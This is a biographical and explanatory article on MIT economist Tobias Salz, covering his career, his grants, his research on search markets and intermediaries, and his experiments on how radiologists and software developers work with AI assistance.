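# Tobias Salz: an economist of search markets who studies how people work with AI

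## Training, appointments and the move into AI research

Tobias Salz is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and how particular markets work. Most of his papers concern markets in which people have to look for each other or compare offers, such as taxi rides, car loans and web search. He has also worked on two large sets of experiments about people who use AI at work, one with radiologists and one with software developers. In his August 2026 CV, Salz lists fifteen papers as published, accepted or in circulation. Four concern AI, and three of those come from the radiology project.

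A few terms from economics recur in all this work. A search friction is the time, effort or money that buyers and sellers spend to find each other or compare offers. For example, a passenger looking for a cab and a driver looking for a passenger both face one. Search frictions leave room for intermediaries, which are firms such as brokers or platforms that operate between buyers and sellers. An intermediary can spare its customers the search, but it can also charge them more because they dislike searching. Economists need data on the particular market to tell which effect is larger.

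Economists often build a structural model to predict what would happen under a rule that nobody has tried. They first write equations for how people choose. For example, a cab driver might keep working as long as another hour pays more than stopping is worth. They then use records of real choices to estimate the unknown numbers in those equations (the parameters), such as how much drivers value stopping. Finally, they change the rule in the model, perhaps by adding taxi licences, and compute what the same drivers would do. The weak point is the assumed description of choice, since there are no data on how people behave under an untried policy.

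A randomized experiment needs fewer assumptions. Chance decides who gets a treatment, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a researcher can attribute later differences to the treatment. The change the treatment causes is called the treatment effect. Chance differences between the groups never disappear completely, so economists report the effect with a standard error (SE), which measures the estimate's statistical uncertainty. A range of about two SEs on either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval. An experiment on its own cannot predict the effect of a treatment that nobody administered, which is one reason to pair it with a model, as Salz often does. A short biography in the competition-policy magazine ProMarket, titled *Tobias Salz*, describes research that combines theory with new data sources or experiments.

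### Education and posts

Salz earned a Diplom in economics, a German degree roughly equivalent to a master's, from the University of Bonn in 2010. As part of the degree, he spent a visiting year at the University of Chicago in 2008–09 on a fellowship from the German Academic Exchange Service. He earned his doctorate from New York University in 2016, with a committee of John Asker, Guillaume Fréchette, Kei Kawai and Alessandro Lizzeri. He wrote his paper on New York taxis with Fréchette and Lizzeri.

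An older CV lists Salz's next posts by month. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia University for a year from July 2016, then an assistant professor there until December 2018. He moved to MIT in January 2019, and that May he became a faculty research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of economists in the United States. He spent the 2021–22 academic year away from MIT, at Harvard in the autumn and at Yale from January to June.

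MIT made Salz an associate professor in July 2023. American universities sometimes promote people to that rank before deciding on tenure, and Salz marked the post "untenured" in an earlier CV. He had removed the word by the version dated May 4 (Salz, 2026), but his title still included a career-development chair. By July, he listed a new associate professorship that began in 2026, without the chair. *Meet the 2026 tenured professors in the School of Humanities* (Daniel, 2026), a September announcement, explains the change by naming Salz among five faculty members to whom the school granted tenure that year.

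His professional standing comes from his work in industrial organization. He has taught MIT's graduate courses in the field, co-organized its meeting at the NBER's 2024 Summer Institute, and served as scientific director of the 2026 conference of the European Association for Research in Industrial Economics. He has advised or co-advised fourteen doctoral students, three of whom (Milena Almagro, Guy Aridor and Nathaniel Hickok) are also his coauthors. Before 2022, his outside research funding came from the Russell Sage Foundation and two NBER grants for the economics of transportation.

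### The dated record of the move into AI

Salz worked with experiments well before he worked on AI. His CV from the start of his time at Columbia, which still marks several 2016 talks as scheduled, lists experimental economics as a research interest, after industrial organization and applied econometrics. One of its working papers, with Emanuel Vespa, uses a laboratory experiment to evaluate a method for estimating how a few firms compete over time. Nothing in that CV concerns AI. By January 2023, Salz had replaced experimental economics with applied microeconomics in his list of interests, even though he had added the radiology experiment to his working papers.

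The earliest dated record of Salz's AI work predates the grants that paid for much of it. Agarwal (2022) registered a trial with radiologists, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, on January 13, 2022, and gave February 5, 2021 as the date MIT's ethics committee approved the research. Salz's name does not appear in the public entry, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), a radiology paper he wrote with three coauthors, cites the trial's registration number. The approval came almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the interest in chatbots that followed cannot have prompted the project.

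It may have begun even earlier. The same paper acknowledges funding from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, and Salz reports a grant from that school's research fund for 2020–21. If these are the same funding, the radiology work was funded before it had ethical approval. This is a guess based only on the school's name appearing in both places.

The record is firmer from 2022, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (a grant-maker separate from MIT's Sloan School of Management) awarded $499,640 for a project by Salz and his MIT colleague Nikhil Agarwal. According to the foundation's *To investigate how humans and machines collaborate on making decisions* (2022), the two wanted to know how experts combine a machine's prediction with information the AI lacks, such as a patient's clinical history. They planned to model decisions with and without AI assistance, in which a person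 sees the AI's prediction but still makes the decision, and then test the models on radiologists reading chest X-rays. The foundation expected the results to matter for financial transactions and risk assessment too.

A second grant for the same work came from the North American office of J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that promotes randomized experiments. Salz has been affiliated with that office since January 2022, the month of the funding round. That June, Agarwal (2022) planned for 250 radiologists in the teleradiology version of the registration, up from the 30 to 35 planned for the first trial.

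In July 2023, MIT's president and provost called for short papers on the effects of generative AI. They received 75 proposals and funded 27. According to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, one of these was an experiment with Microsoft, led by Salz and Mert Demirer, on whether the coding assistant Copilot makes developers more productive. Salz's CV lists a "Generative AI Impact Award" with Demirer for the same year. This is almost certainly the same grant, although MIT did not use that name in its announcement.

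Salz's newest grant is from Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), a programme of MIT's computing college, for a project titled "Can A Market for AI-Crawling Keep the Open Web Alive?" (Diehl 2026, *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*). Crawling is the automatic copying of web pages, which AI companies do on a large scale. Salz proposes a structural model of how generative AI changes the incentive to produce content. Presumably, the worry is that readers who get an answer from a chatbot no longer visit the page it drew on, so publishers earn less from that page. A market for crawling would let them charge for the copying.

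| Years | Funder | Partner | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–25 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Agarwal | How experts combine their own information with AI predictions | $499,640 |
| From 2022 | J-PAL North America | Agarwal | Radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI | Not stated |
| 2023 | MIT, call on generative AI | Demirer | Copilot and the productivity of developers | $50,000–70,000 |
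| 2026–27 | MIT SERC | None listed | AI crawling and the incentive to produce web content | Up to $92,000 |

Salz gives no reason for the move in any of these documents. One possible reason is his earlier research on consumer data. MIT's economics department, on its profile page *Tobias Salz*, describes a line of research, separate from his work on markets and transportation, that covers both the abundance of consumer data and the advances in AI that this abundance makes possible. That description fits a paper on European data regulation that Salz wrote with Aridor and Yeon-Koo Che, but it fits the radiology project poorly, since chest X-rays are not consumer data and the experiment is about doctors' judgment. The department seems to have grouped varied papers for convenience rather than to explain how one led to the next.

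There is better evidence that Salz's methods carried over. Agarwal and Salz proposed to J-PAL a randomized experiment combined with a model of how people decide. In the 2022 registration, Agarwal noted that having each radiologist read the same cases under every condition would make such a model easier to estimate. This is the approach of structural industrial organization, applied to a doctor weighing two sources of information instead of a consumer weighing two offers. The SERC project is closer to Salz's earlier work on markets because it concerns AI's effect on a market rather than its use as an assistant to one expert.

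### The collaborators

Both AI projects needed people from outside industrial organization, and the radiology project needed them most. Agarwal works on health care and market design (the study of rules for matching people with, for example, jobs or donor organs). Pranav Rajpurkar, of the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School, is the team's specialist in medical AI. Alex Moehring was at MIT's Sloan School in 2023 and later moved to the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. He and Rajpurkar coauthored all three radiology papers that Salz lists.

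Stanford University Hospital helped the team get its data. In a later version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also thank radiologists at Stanford and Mount Sinai, including Matthew Lungren and Curtis Langlotz, as well as Steven Truong of the company VinBrain.

Demirer, who worked with Salz on the software project, is closer to him in training. On the Microsoft podcast *AI and the economy with Brendan Lucier and Mert Demirer*, Demirer described a career in industrial organization focused mainly on firms and their productivity. Leon Musolff, a professor of business economics and public policy at Wharton, is Salz's only coauthor on both the Copilot paper (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) and the study of web search, as Knowledge at Wharton's coverage of the search study shows. Kevin Zheyuan Cui of Princeton and two Microsoft economists, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, also coauthored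 the Copilot paper.

The Microsoft connection is relevant because Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the participating companies designed and ran the software experiments, and that the researchers analysed the data. Salz and his coauthors therefore had to work with what three companies had already decided to do, whereas they chose the treatments themselves in their radiology research.

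### What Salz has said about AI

Outside the research papers, Salz comes closest to stating a view on AI in a 2022 grant proposal, J-PAL's *Combining Radiological Expertise with Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnostic Imaging*, which he and Agarwal wrote in the first person plural. They expect that AI could lower the cost of reading medical images and widen access to good radiology. They also call human input "indispensable in the foreseeable future" for technical, legal and regulatory reasons.

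The two use this as a premise for a study of collaboration, and they offer no evidence for it in the proposal. Two of the three reasons are about law and regulation, so the claim could hold even if an AI system read X-rays better than any doctor. Progress in AI can overturn only the technical reason, and the proposal dates from ten months before ChatGPT's release.

In the rest of the proposal, Agarwal and Salz were more open about what people add. They planned to measure the value of information that the AI lacks. They also planned to test, without assuming either answer, whether radiologists rely too heavily on the AI's prediction (automation bias) or give it too little weight (automation neglect).

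The Sloan Foundation's grant description is more cheerful and refers to learning to work alongside "our new robotic friends", but those are the foundation's words, not Salz's. Demirer, rather than Salz, spoke in MIT Sloan's coverage of the Copilot study and on Microsoft's podcast. Salz's article for ProMarket, written with coauthors, is about Google's dominance in web search. A brief search turned up no interview in which Salz discusses AI, and no statement by him on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or catastrophic risk.

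## Research on markets: taxis, brokers, data and web search

Five papers show the range of Salz's research on markets, from taxis that cannot find passengers to web users who misjudge a rival search engine.

### Taxis in New York

In 2011 and 2012, only yellow cabs could pick up passengers who hailed them on a New York street. Each cab needed a city licence called a medallion, and there were about 13,500 of them. The city also fixed the fares, so prices could not rise at rush hour and people waited instead. In *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz found that drivers spent 5 to 16 minutes looking for their next passenger, depending on the time of day, while the average ride lasted 12 minutes.

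They wanted to separate two causes of this waste, the cap on medallions and search friction on the street. Uber had addressed both at once by adding cars and matching them with passengers through an app, so no one could tell from its success which cause mattered more.

Their data covered every yellow-cab trip in the two years, but not the people who waited for a cab or gave up. They simulated cabs and passengers moving around Manhattan to find how many rides to expect for any number of cabs and waiting passengers at a given traffic speed. They then worked backwards from the actual rides, cabs, traffic speed and drivers' search times to infer how many passengers had been waiting, and for how long.

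In their structural model, drivers decide each day whether to start a shift and when to stop. According to the estimates, a 1% rise in earnings throughout the day leads to about 1.8% more hours of driving. Other economists found 1.2% in an experiment on Uber data, which is close enough to make the model believable, though its drivers may respond a little too strongly to earnings.

The table shows the model's predictions under four changes. Consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, has to be measured in minutes here because fares never varied.

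| Simulated change | Rides per day | Passengers' wait | Drivers' hourly revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more medallions | +8.3% | −6.0% | −0.4% | +5.0% |
| One dispatcher for all cabs | +12.2% | −1.9% | +4.6% | +6.9% |
| Dispatcher for half the cabs, passengers assigned to a half | −21.8% | +26.0% | −5.4% | −14.2% |
| Dispatcher for half the cabs, passengers choose | −2.8% | +7.7% | −6.4% | +0.3% |

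More medallions would hardly have hurt drivers, because extra cabs shorten waits and so attract passengers who make up for most of the added competition. If demand had stayed fixed, drivers' hourly revenue would have fallen by 2.7%. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that, at existing fares, the best number of medallions is about 21,000, roughly 55% above the cap. They present this figure as speculative, and it ignores congestion and pollution.

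The dispatcher in the model sends each passenger the nearest empty cab within a mile. This helps both passengers and drivers, but passengers' waits barely fall. The dispatcher uses only empty cabs, and on crowded streets a busy cab about to drop someone off around the corner can be quicker than an empty one half a mile away. Dispatch reduces waits much more in a sparse city. When the same potential passengers and cabs are spread over three times the area, waits rise by 90% under street hailing, but with a dispatcher they are only 12% above Manhattan's.

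Fréchette and colleagues conclude that competition between platforms does harm because it splits the market and leaves the average passenger farther from the nearest available cab. In their model, even two rival dispatchers do slightly worse than the old street-hailing system. The size of the harm depends on how passengers end up on a platform. They lose heavily if the model assigns them to one, but if they can pick the faster platform, their loss disappears and drivers lose instead. Passengers who can either use an app or hail a cab on the street are surely closer to the second case, so the larger estimated losses look too pessimistic. The three economists are more confident in the direction of their results than in the size.

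For a regulator, this means that raising the cap and improving the matching would both have helped, and that a new app has a drawback as well as a benefit if it divides the same cabs and passengers.

### Why brokers can help people who never hire one

Nearly all businesses in New York must hire a private waste carter, and they negotiate individually, often by phone. Unlike taxi passengers, who pay a fixed fare, they have to search for a price as well as a provider. In 1995 the city created a regulator to free the trade from organized crime, and that regulator collects the contracts. *Intermediation and Competition in Search Markets* (Salz, 2020) uses its records from 2009 to 2014, which cover about 100 carters and more than 100,000 customers.

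About 13% of the customers hired a broker, who invites carters to bid for the contract. Carters charged these customers about $1.55 less per cubic yard, or some 13% less, than they charged similar customers who searched for themselves. But the median broker added a 34% commission, and after commission the brokered customers paid about $4.47 more. Salz argues that they hire brokers because they find it especially burdensome to call carters and haggle.

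Salz could not measure that cost from prices alone, since a business may pay a high price because it is expensive to serve or because it asked few carters. He separated the two using the brokers' auctions, where the rules of competitive bidding let him work back from the winning prices to the carters' costs. With those costs, he could infer from prices in the ordinary market how many quotes customers had collected. He could then infer the search cost from the number of quotes, since a customer stops calling when the next quote would save less than it costs to get. Salz estimated that search costs make up about 8% to 15% of customers' total expenses.

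Brokers can also lower prices for businesses that never use them. Here is how, with invented numbers:

1. Ten businesses call a carter, who can serve any of them at a cost of $80 and quotes either $100 or $120. Four have a rival offer of $105. The other six dislike searching so much that they accept the first quote they get. The carter cannot tell which kind is calling.
2. A quote of $100 always wins and earns $20. A quote of $120 earns $40 but wins only six times in ten, for an average of $24. The carter therefore quotes $120.
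3. A broker now takes over four of the six businesses that dislike searching. Only two of the remaining six callers would accept $120, so that quote now earns about $13 on average. The carter switches to $100.
4. The two businesses that still accept the first quote save $20 each, although they have neither hired a broker nor searched any harder.

*Empirical Models of Search*, a set of lecture slides from an MIT graduate course on MIT OpenCourseWare, calls this indirect benefit a search externality. In Salz's full model, carters' costs differ and customers can change how many quotes they collect, but the logic is the same.

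When Salz removed brokers from the estimated model, their former customers paid an average of $445 more a year, or 11.7%. Businesses that had always searched for themselves paid $64 more, or 2.5%. There are many more of these businesses, so a study that left them out would understate the benefit of brokers to customers by more than 42%. Salz puts the total gain from brokers at between $4.3 million and $12.6 million a year. The range is wide because he had no data on what it costs to run a brokerage.

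These figures depend on the model explaining price differences correctly, an assumption that the MIT slides list among the common problems of empirical search models. Salz acknowledges that the model would exaggerate cost differences between carters if some sites were awkward to serve in ways that every carter can see but the data do not record. It would then also exaggerate the gain from steering customers to the cheapest carter. Brokers also seem to sell more than search. Customers with more waste use them more often than the model can explain by search costs alone, so Salz had to add a term for brokers' extra appeal to these customers.

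Still, the main policy point does not depend on exact figures. A regulator who looked only at the brokers' commissions would see customers paying more but miss the effect on everyone else's prices.

### The price of a minute in Prague

The New York taxi data could not show the dollar value of a minute of waiting, because fares never changed. Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague, provided the missing price variation. "It's like an eBay for taxis," Salz told MIT News, in Dizikes (2025), *If time is money, here’s one way consumers value it*. When a passenger requests a ride, the app typically asks four nearby taxi drivers for offers. The passenger sees each offer's price, waiting time, car and driver rating, and can accept one or reject them all.

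Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids from 2016 to 2018. In most auctions, some offer was faster but dearer than another. The model gives each offer a score that falls with its price and with its waiting time, and the passenger is likelier to choose an offer with a higher score. The value of time is then a ratio:

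value of a minute = (fall in score from one more minute) ÷ (fall in score from one more dollar)

Drivers may bid more when demand is unusually high, such as after a big sporting event. Passengers who badly need a ride would then accept high prices, which would make them look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct for this, Buchholz and colleagues used the fact that some drivers always bid more than others. The app picks drivers by distance, so whether a passenger meets an expensive one is largely luck.

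They put the average value of time at $13.21 an hour in their summary and $14.05 in their detailed estimates, or about 22 to 23 cents a minute. The most impatient quarter of passengers valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the least impatient quarter. Both averages are well above Prague's average wage of roughly $9.50 an hour, probably because people who take taxis earn more than most. These averages are not a general estimate of what time is worth.

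Because the same passengers kept coming back, the team could also estimate each one's preferences, and so could the app. This raises the question of what would happen if Liftago set personalized prices. The team simulated several pricing rules for evening rides on the app's most common route, with these results in millions of dollars:

| Pricing rule | Platform's profit | Drivers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
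|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers bid, platform takes 10% (actual system) | 0.42 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 2.62 |
| Platform sets prices without personal data or waiting times | 1.17 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Platform charges more for shorter waits | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.18 |
| Platform sets personalized prices | 1.26 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 2.28 |

In the abstract, Buchholz and colleagues report that personalized pricing raises overall surplus by 5.2% and lowers consumer surplus by 2.5%, compared with a platform that sets prices without personal data. Compared with the auctions Liftago actually ran, overall surplus is about 13% lower. Salz's remark to Dizikes that "the majority of consumers still benefit" also refers to the first comparison. There, 62.5% of consumers gain because the platform lowers prices to win over people who would otherwise refuse, but those least sensitive to price and waiting lose about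 half their surplus.

Nearly all of the harm to passengers therefore comes from the platform setting prices, and very little from its use of personal data. A ban on personalized pricing would do little for passengers if the platform still set prices. Buchholz and colleagues also suggest that charging by waiting time could capture much of the profit without personal data. But in their table this adds only 0.7% to the platform's profit, compared with 7.8% for full personalization, so a platform would still have a strong reason to want the data.

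### Data regulation and Google's lead

Privacy law limits how firms can collect such data. Salz, Aridor and Che studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) using records from an intermediary that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the law took effect, the firm could observe fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. The economists attribute this to people who had protected their privacy by deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor. Each deletion made an old visitor look like a new one. Once these people could refuse tracking instead, they left the data altogether, and the remaining records had fewer returning visitors mistaken for new ones. Longer histories make behaviour easier to predict, which partly offset the firm's loss from observing fewer consumers.

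This resembles the mechanism in the waste market. When one group leaves, the firm changes how it sees or treats those who stay. The people who stayed got lower prices in the case of brokers, while under GDPR they became easier to predict, which may or may not benefit them.

Salz studied why so many people stay with Google for web search when they could switch for free. He ran a randomized field experiment with Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and Musolff. According to ProMarket's summary of their article, Google is better than its competitors, but consumers overestimate by how much. Inattention and default settings also help keep people from switching.

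The mix of causes matters for competition policy because each calls for a different remedy. Making people choose a search engine would be enough only if defaults were the sole cause, because someone who overrates Google will choose it again, and someone who pays no attention will not reconsider later. The five economists therefore think these forces limit what the proposed antitrust remedies can achieve. They still think Google's position can be remedied, since they promise a way to fix it in their article's title. According to Salz's CV, the *American Economic Review* had conditionally accepted the research paper by August 2026.

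Salz has also taken part in the policy debate more directly, co-writing two articles in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2023, each with ten other authors. One is about consumer protection on large digital platforms. The other, "More Competitive Search Through Regulation", supports using regulation to increase competition in search.

### The link to the AI work

Salz told Dizikes that the common theme of his market research is a broad interest in "information frictions", such as not knowing where to find a trading partner or what that partner would pay, and in how firms can use them. He did not mention AI, so the connection to AI that follows is an interpretation.

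The businesses in the waste market get information by making phone calls, and they stop when another call is not worth the trouble. A radiologist also spends time and effort getting information from an image, and an AI prediction provides some of it with little effort. Google's users, by contrast, are mistaken about how good the alternative is, and a doctor can likewise misjudge how good an AI system is.

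The method also carries over to his research on AI. In the taxi, waste and Prague papers, Salz and his coauthors infer what people know or want from what they choose. His laboratory study with Vespa tested this kind of inference, because the researchers set the participants' payoffs themselves and could compare the estimates with the truth. The radiology project also allows a check that the taxi and waste records did not, because the researchers could decide what information each doctor saw.

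## The radiology experiment: when does AI help an expert?

Salz, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar tested whether radiologists read X-rays more accurately when they see an AI's predictions. If an AI reads X-rays better than most doctors, a hospital could use it to replace them or to advise them. Advice looks safer because a doctor can ignore a bad prediction, and it also makes use of information that only the doctor has, such as the patient's clinical history. The researchers first circulated their results in July 2023. In the August 2026 version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), they report that the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but that seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

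### How the experiment worked

The team recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. They saw each X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

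The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several findings. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example predictions and data on its performance.

For each finding, a radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up. The main results concern two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, in which part of the lung looks filled with something other than air. The other is an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

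The team used three designs because each has a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Comparison | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients with and without AI | Never shows how AI changes a doctor's view of one patient |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Doctors may remember earlier sessions |
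| 3 | 35 | 50 | Same patients, first without AI and then with it | Mixes the effect of AI with that of a second look |

The average results were similar in all three designs. In design 2, AI predictions from an earlier session had no visible effect on later readings, so memory does not seem to have been a problem.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong.

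### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

The AI had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. This means that if one patient with a finding and one without it are picked at random, there is an 85% chance that the AI gives the higher probability to the patient who has the finding. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have done better than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.88.

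With AI assistance, the radiologists' probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions, but their average error did not fall. This error, the distance between their probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict, was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and AI assistance changed it by +0.003 (SE 0.004). The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 2% to a worsening of about 5%, so a large average benefit is very unlikely. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4.0%.

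The AI's measured performance depends on the choice of panel. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists with the other participants' own unaided readings, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and AI assistance made radiologists' readings slightly worse. When they kept the specialists but used their average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, assistance reduced error by about 3%. AI assistance brought no large gain in any of these checks, but the claim that the AI beats most radiologists is less secure. The benefit of clinical history also disappears if the standard comes from participants who never saw the history, as one would expect.

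The average effect is near zero because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Assistance helped when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and hurt when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were unsure beforehand, and hurt those who were already confident that the finding was absent. A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment would ignore a useless prediction, so seeing it would not make them do worse on average. The losses therefore suggest that radiologists make mistakes in how they use the AI.

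### Two mistakes in combining information

Bayesian updating is the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25. The strength of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio, here how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if not. A Bayesian multiplies the old odds by this ratio. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the team could add two weights to describe what people really do:

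log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the reader's own information)

A correct Bayesian has b = d = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. This is automation neglect, defined in this model as b < d.

The other mistake is signal dependence neglect. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so much of what the AI detects is already part of the radiologist's opinion. Readers who ignore this overlap treat the prediction as if it came from an independent source. Here is an example with invented evidence and the estimated weights:

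1. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.25.
2. The AI's prediction, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it looks like strong evidence of disease.
3. The estimated reader arrives at odds of 9^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, or about 0.52, and reports 34%.
4. Now suppose that the AI is reacting to a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients with such a shadow, this prediction is slightly more common in those without the disease, and the correct ratio is 0.8.
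5. A Bayesian arrives at odds of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and reports about 17%.

The reader moved up by 14 points but should have moved down by 3. Giving the AI full weight would have made the error larger, because a likelihood ratio of 9 with b = d = 1 leads to 69%. In this case automation neglect reduces the error caused by the other mistake, so simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire.

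Automation neglect alone would not explain the losses. A radiologist who gives their own information its proper weight but underweights the AI's prediction adjusts their estimate in the right direction, just not far enough, which is still no worse than not adjusting it. Signal dependence neglect can lead them to adjust it in the wrong direction, especially when the AI's prediction is in the middle range. The two main findings were present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% sounds low but is twice the usual rate and, taken alone, is evidence of disease. For predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities where a Bayesian would have lowered them.

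The team also sorted individual readings by what signal dependence neglect implies for them. Negative numbers in the table mean less error.

| Expected effect of AI assistance | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for a correct Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (right direction, not too far) | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Unclear (right direction, perhaps too far) | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
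| Hurts (wrong direction) | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to roughly zero, in line with the average result. The estimated model predicts the right signs but understates the sizes. For the readings that AI should help, it predicts a change of only −0.018.

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Some radiologists' probabilities are systematically too high or too low. When the team corrected for this before fitting the model, the weights became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, so automation neglect almost disappeared. The version of the model with signal dependence neglect still fitted better than the alternatives. The team had not registered this modelling procedure in advance, which is another reason to treat the exact weights with caution.

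### Who should read which X-ray?

A hospital could run the AI on every X-ray and use its prediction to decide who makes the diagnosis: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors and radiologists' time. They assumed that a human reading costs $10, with or without AI, and that the AI costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment decisions that a false alarm is half as costly as a missed diagnosis. They did not know the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, so they tried a wide range of values.

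For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. When a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This is because seeing the prediction mainly helps radiologists when it shows with high confidence that the finding is absent, and in those cases the AI alone does better still. When the prediction is uncertain, a radiologist does better without it. There are therefore few cases that the two should decide together, and the paper concludes that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

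The team calculated this advice directly from the experimental results, so it does not depend on the belief model. It does assume that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. If they combined the information correctly, the best policy would be for them to use the AI in many more cases. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. And it assumes that radiologists would read cases as before, although a doctor who knows that the AI referred a case might guess that it is hard.

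There is also a legal obstacle to letting AI decide by itself, because such tools approved in the United States usually support a doctor's decision rather than make it. Yet even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, the calculation assigns nearly half the cases to the AI alone, although the 2022 grant proposal started from the premise that human input is indispensable.

The experiment has other limits. The radiologists filled in structured forms about past patients, so nobody's treatment depended on their answers. They also received no feedback that they could learn from over months. CheXpert is old and provides only probabilities, and the team leaves open whether the results apply to generative AI. A system that explains its reasoning might let doctors see which parts of the image it used, and so recognize the overlap with their own reading. The experiment did not test this, since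 the radiologists received no explanations.

### Which radiologists benefit?

On average, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI on the main findings. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring, Salz and colleagues used data on 140 of the participants to look for ways to do this. Neither years of experience, a chest specialty, familiarity with AI tools nor skill without AI predicted who would benefit.

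The result on skill is surprising, because weaker readers have more room to improve. The same data can easily make it look as if they do improve more. A radiologist who by chance reads some cases badly without AI will look unskilled, and will then seem to improve with AI even if only luck has changed. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship between low skill and improvement.

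The AI's accuracy did matter. On a scale of 0 to 100, assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, but the radiologists evidently could not spot them reliably.

Martin (2026), an outside economist, has since found a more promising predictor in calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their average accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses data on all 227 radiologists. Among those with similar accuracy, one standard deviation of better calibration went with an extra gain from AI of 0.49 percentage points (SE 0.22). This makes sense, since people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. With calibration held fixed,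 less accurate radiologists also gained more. But the relationship between calibration and gains is not statistically significant in several of Martin's smaller samples, and it does not show that training in calibration would help.

Martin also reports that accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. This is compatible with the original result because Martin counts yes-or-no agreement with the panel on 15 findings, many of them rare, while the main paper measures distance from the panel's verdict on two common ones.

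### Rare diseases and real hospitals

In *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Salz and five coauthors tested one argument for keeping radiologists, that they can recognize rare diseases for which an AI has few training examples. The study compared radiologists with CheXzero, a newer system that learned from X-rays and their written reports instead of hand-labelled diseases. The score is how often each ranked two patients in the same order as the specialist panel. Across 79 conditions, CheXzero scored 0.67 and the average radiologist 0.58, and CheXzero also scored higher on rare conditions.

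That weakens the argument from rare diseases, but does not make the AI ready to diagnose them. Someone still has to decide what score should trigger treatment, which is difficult with hardly any positive cases to learn from. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no patient a probability above 50%.

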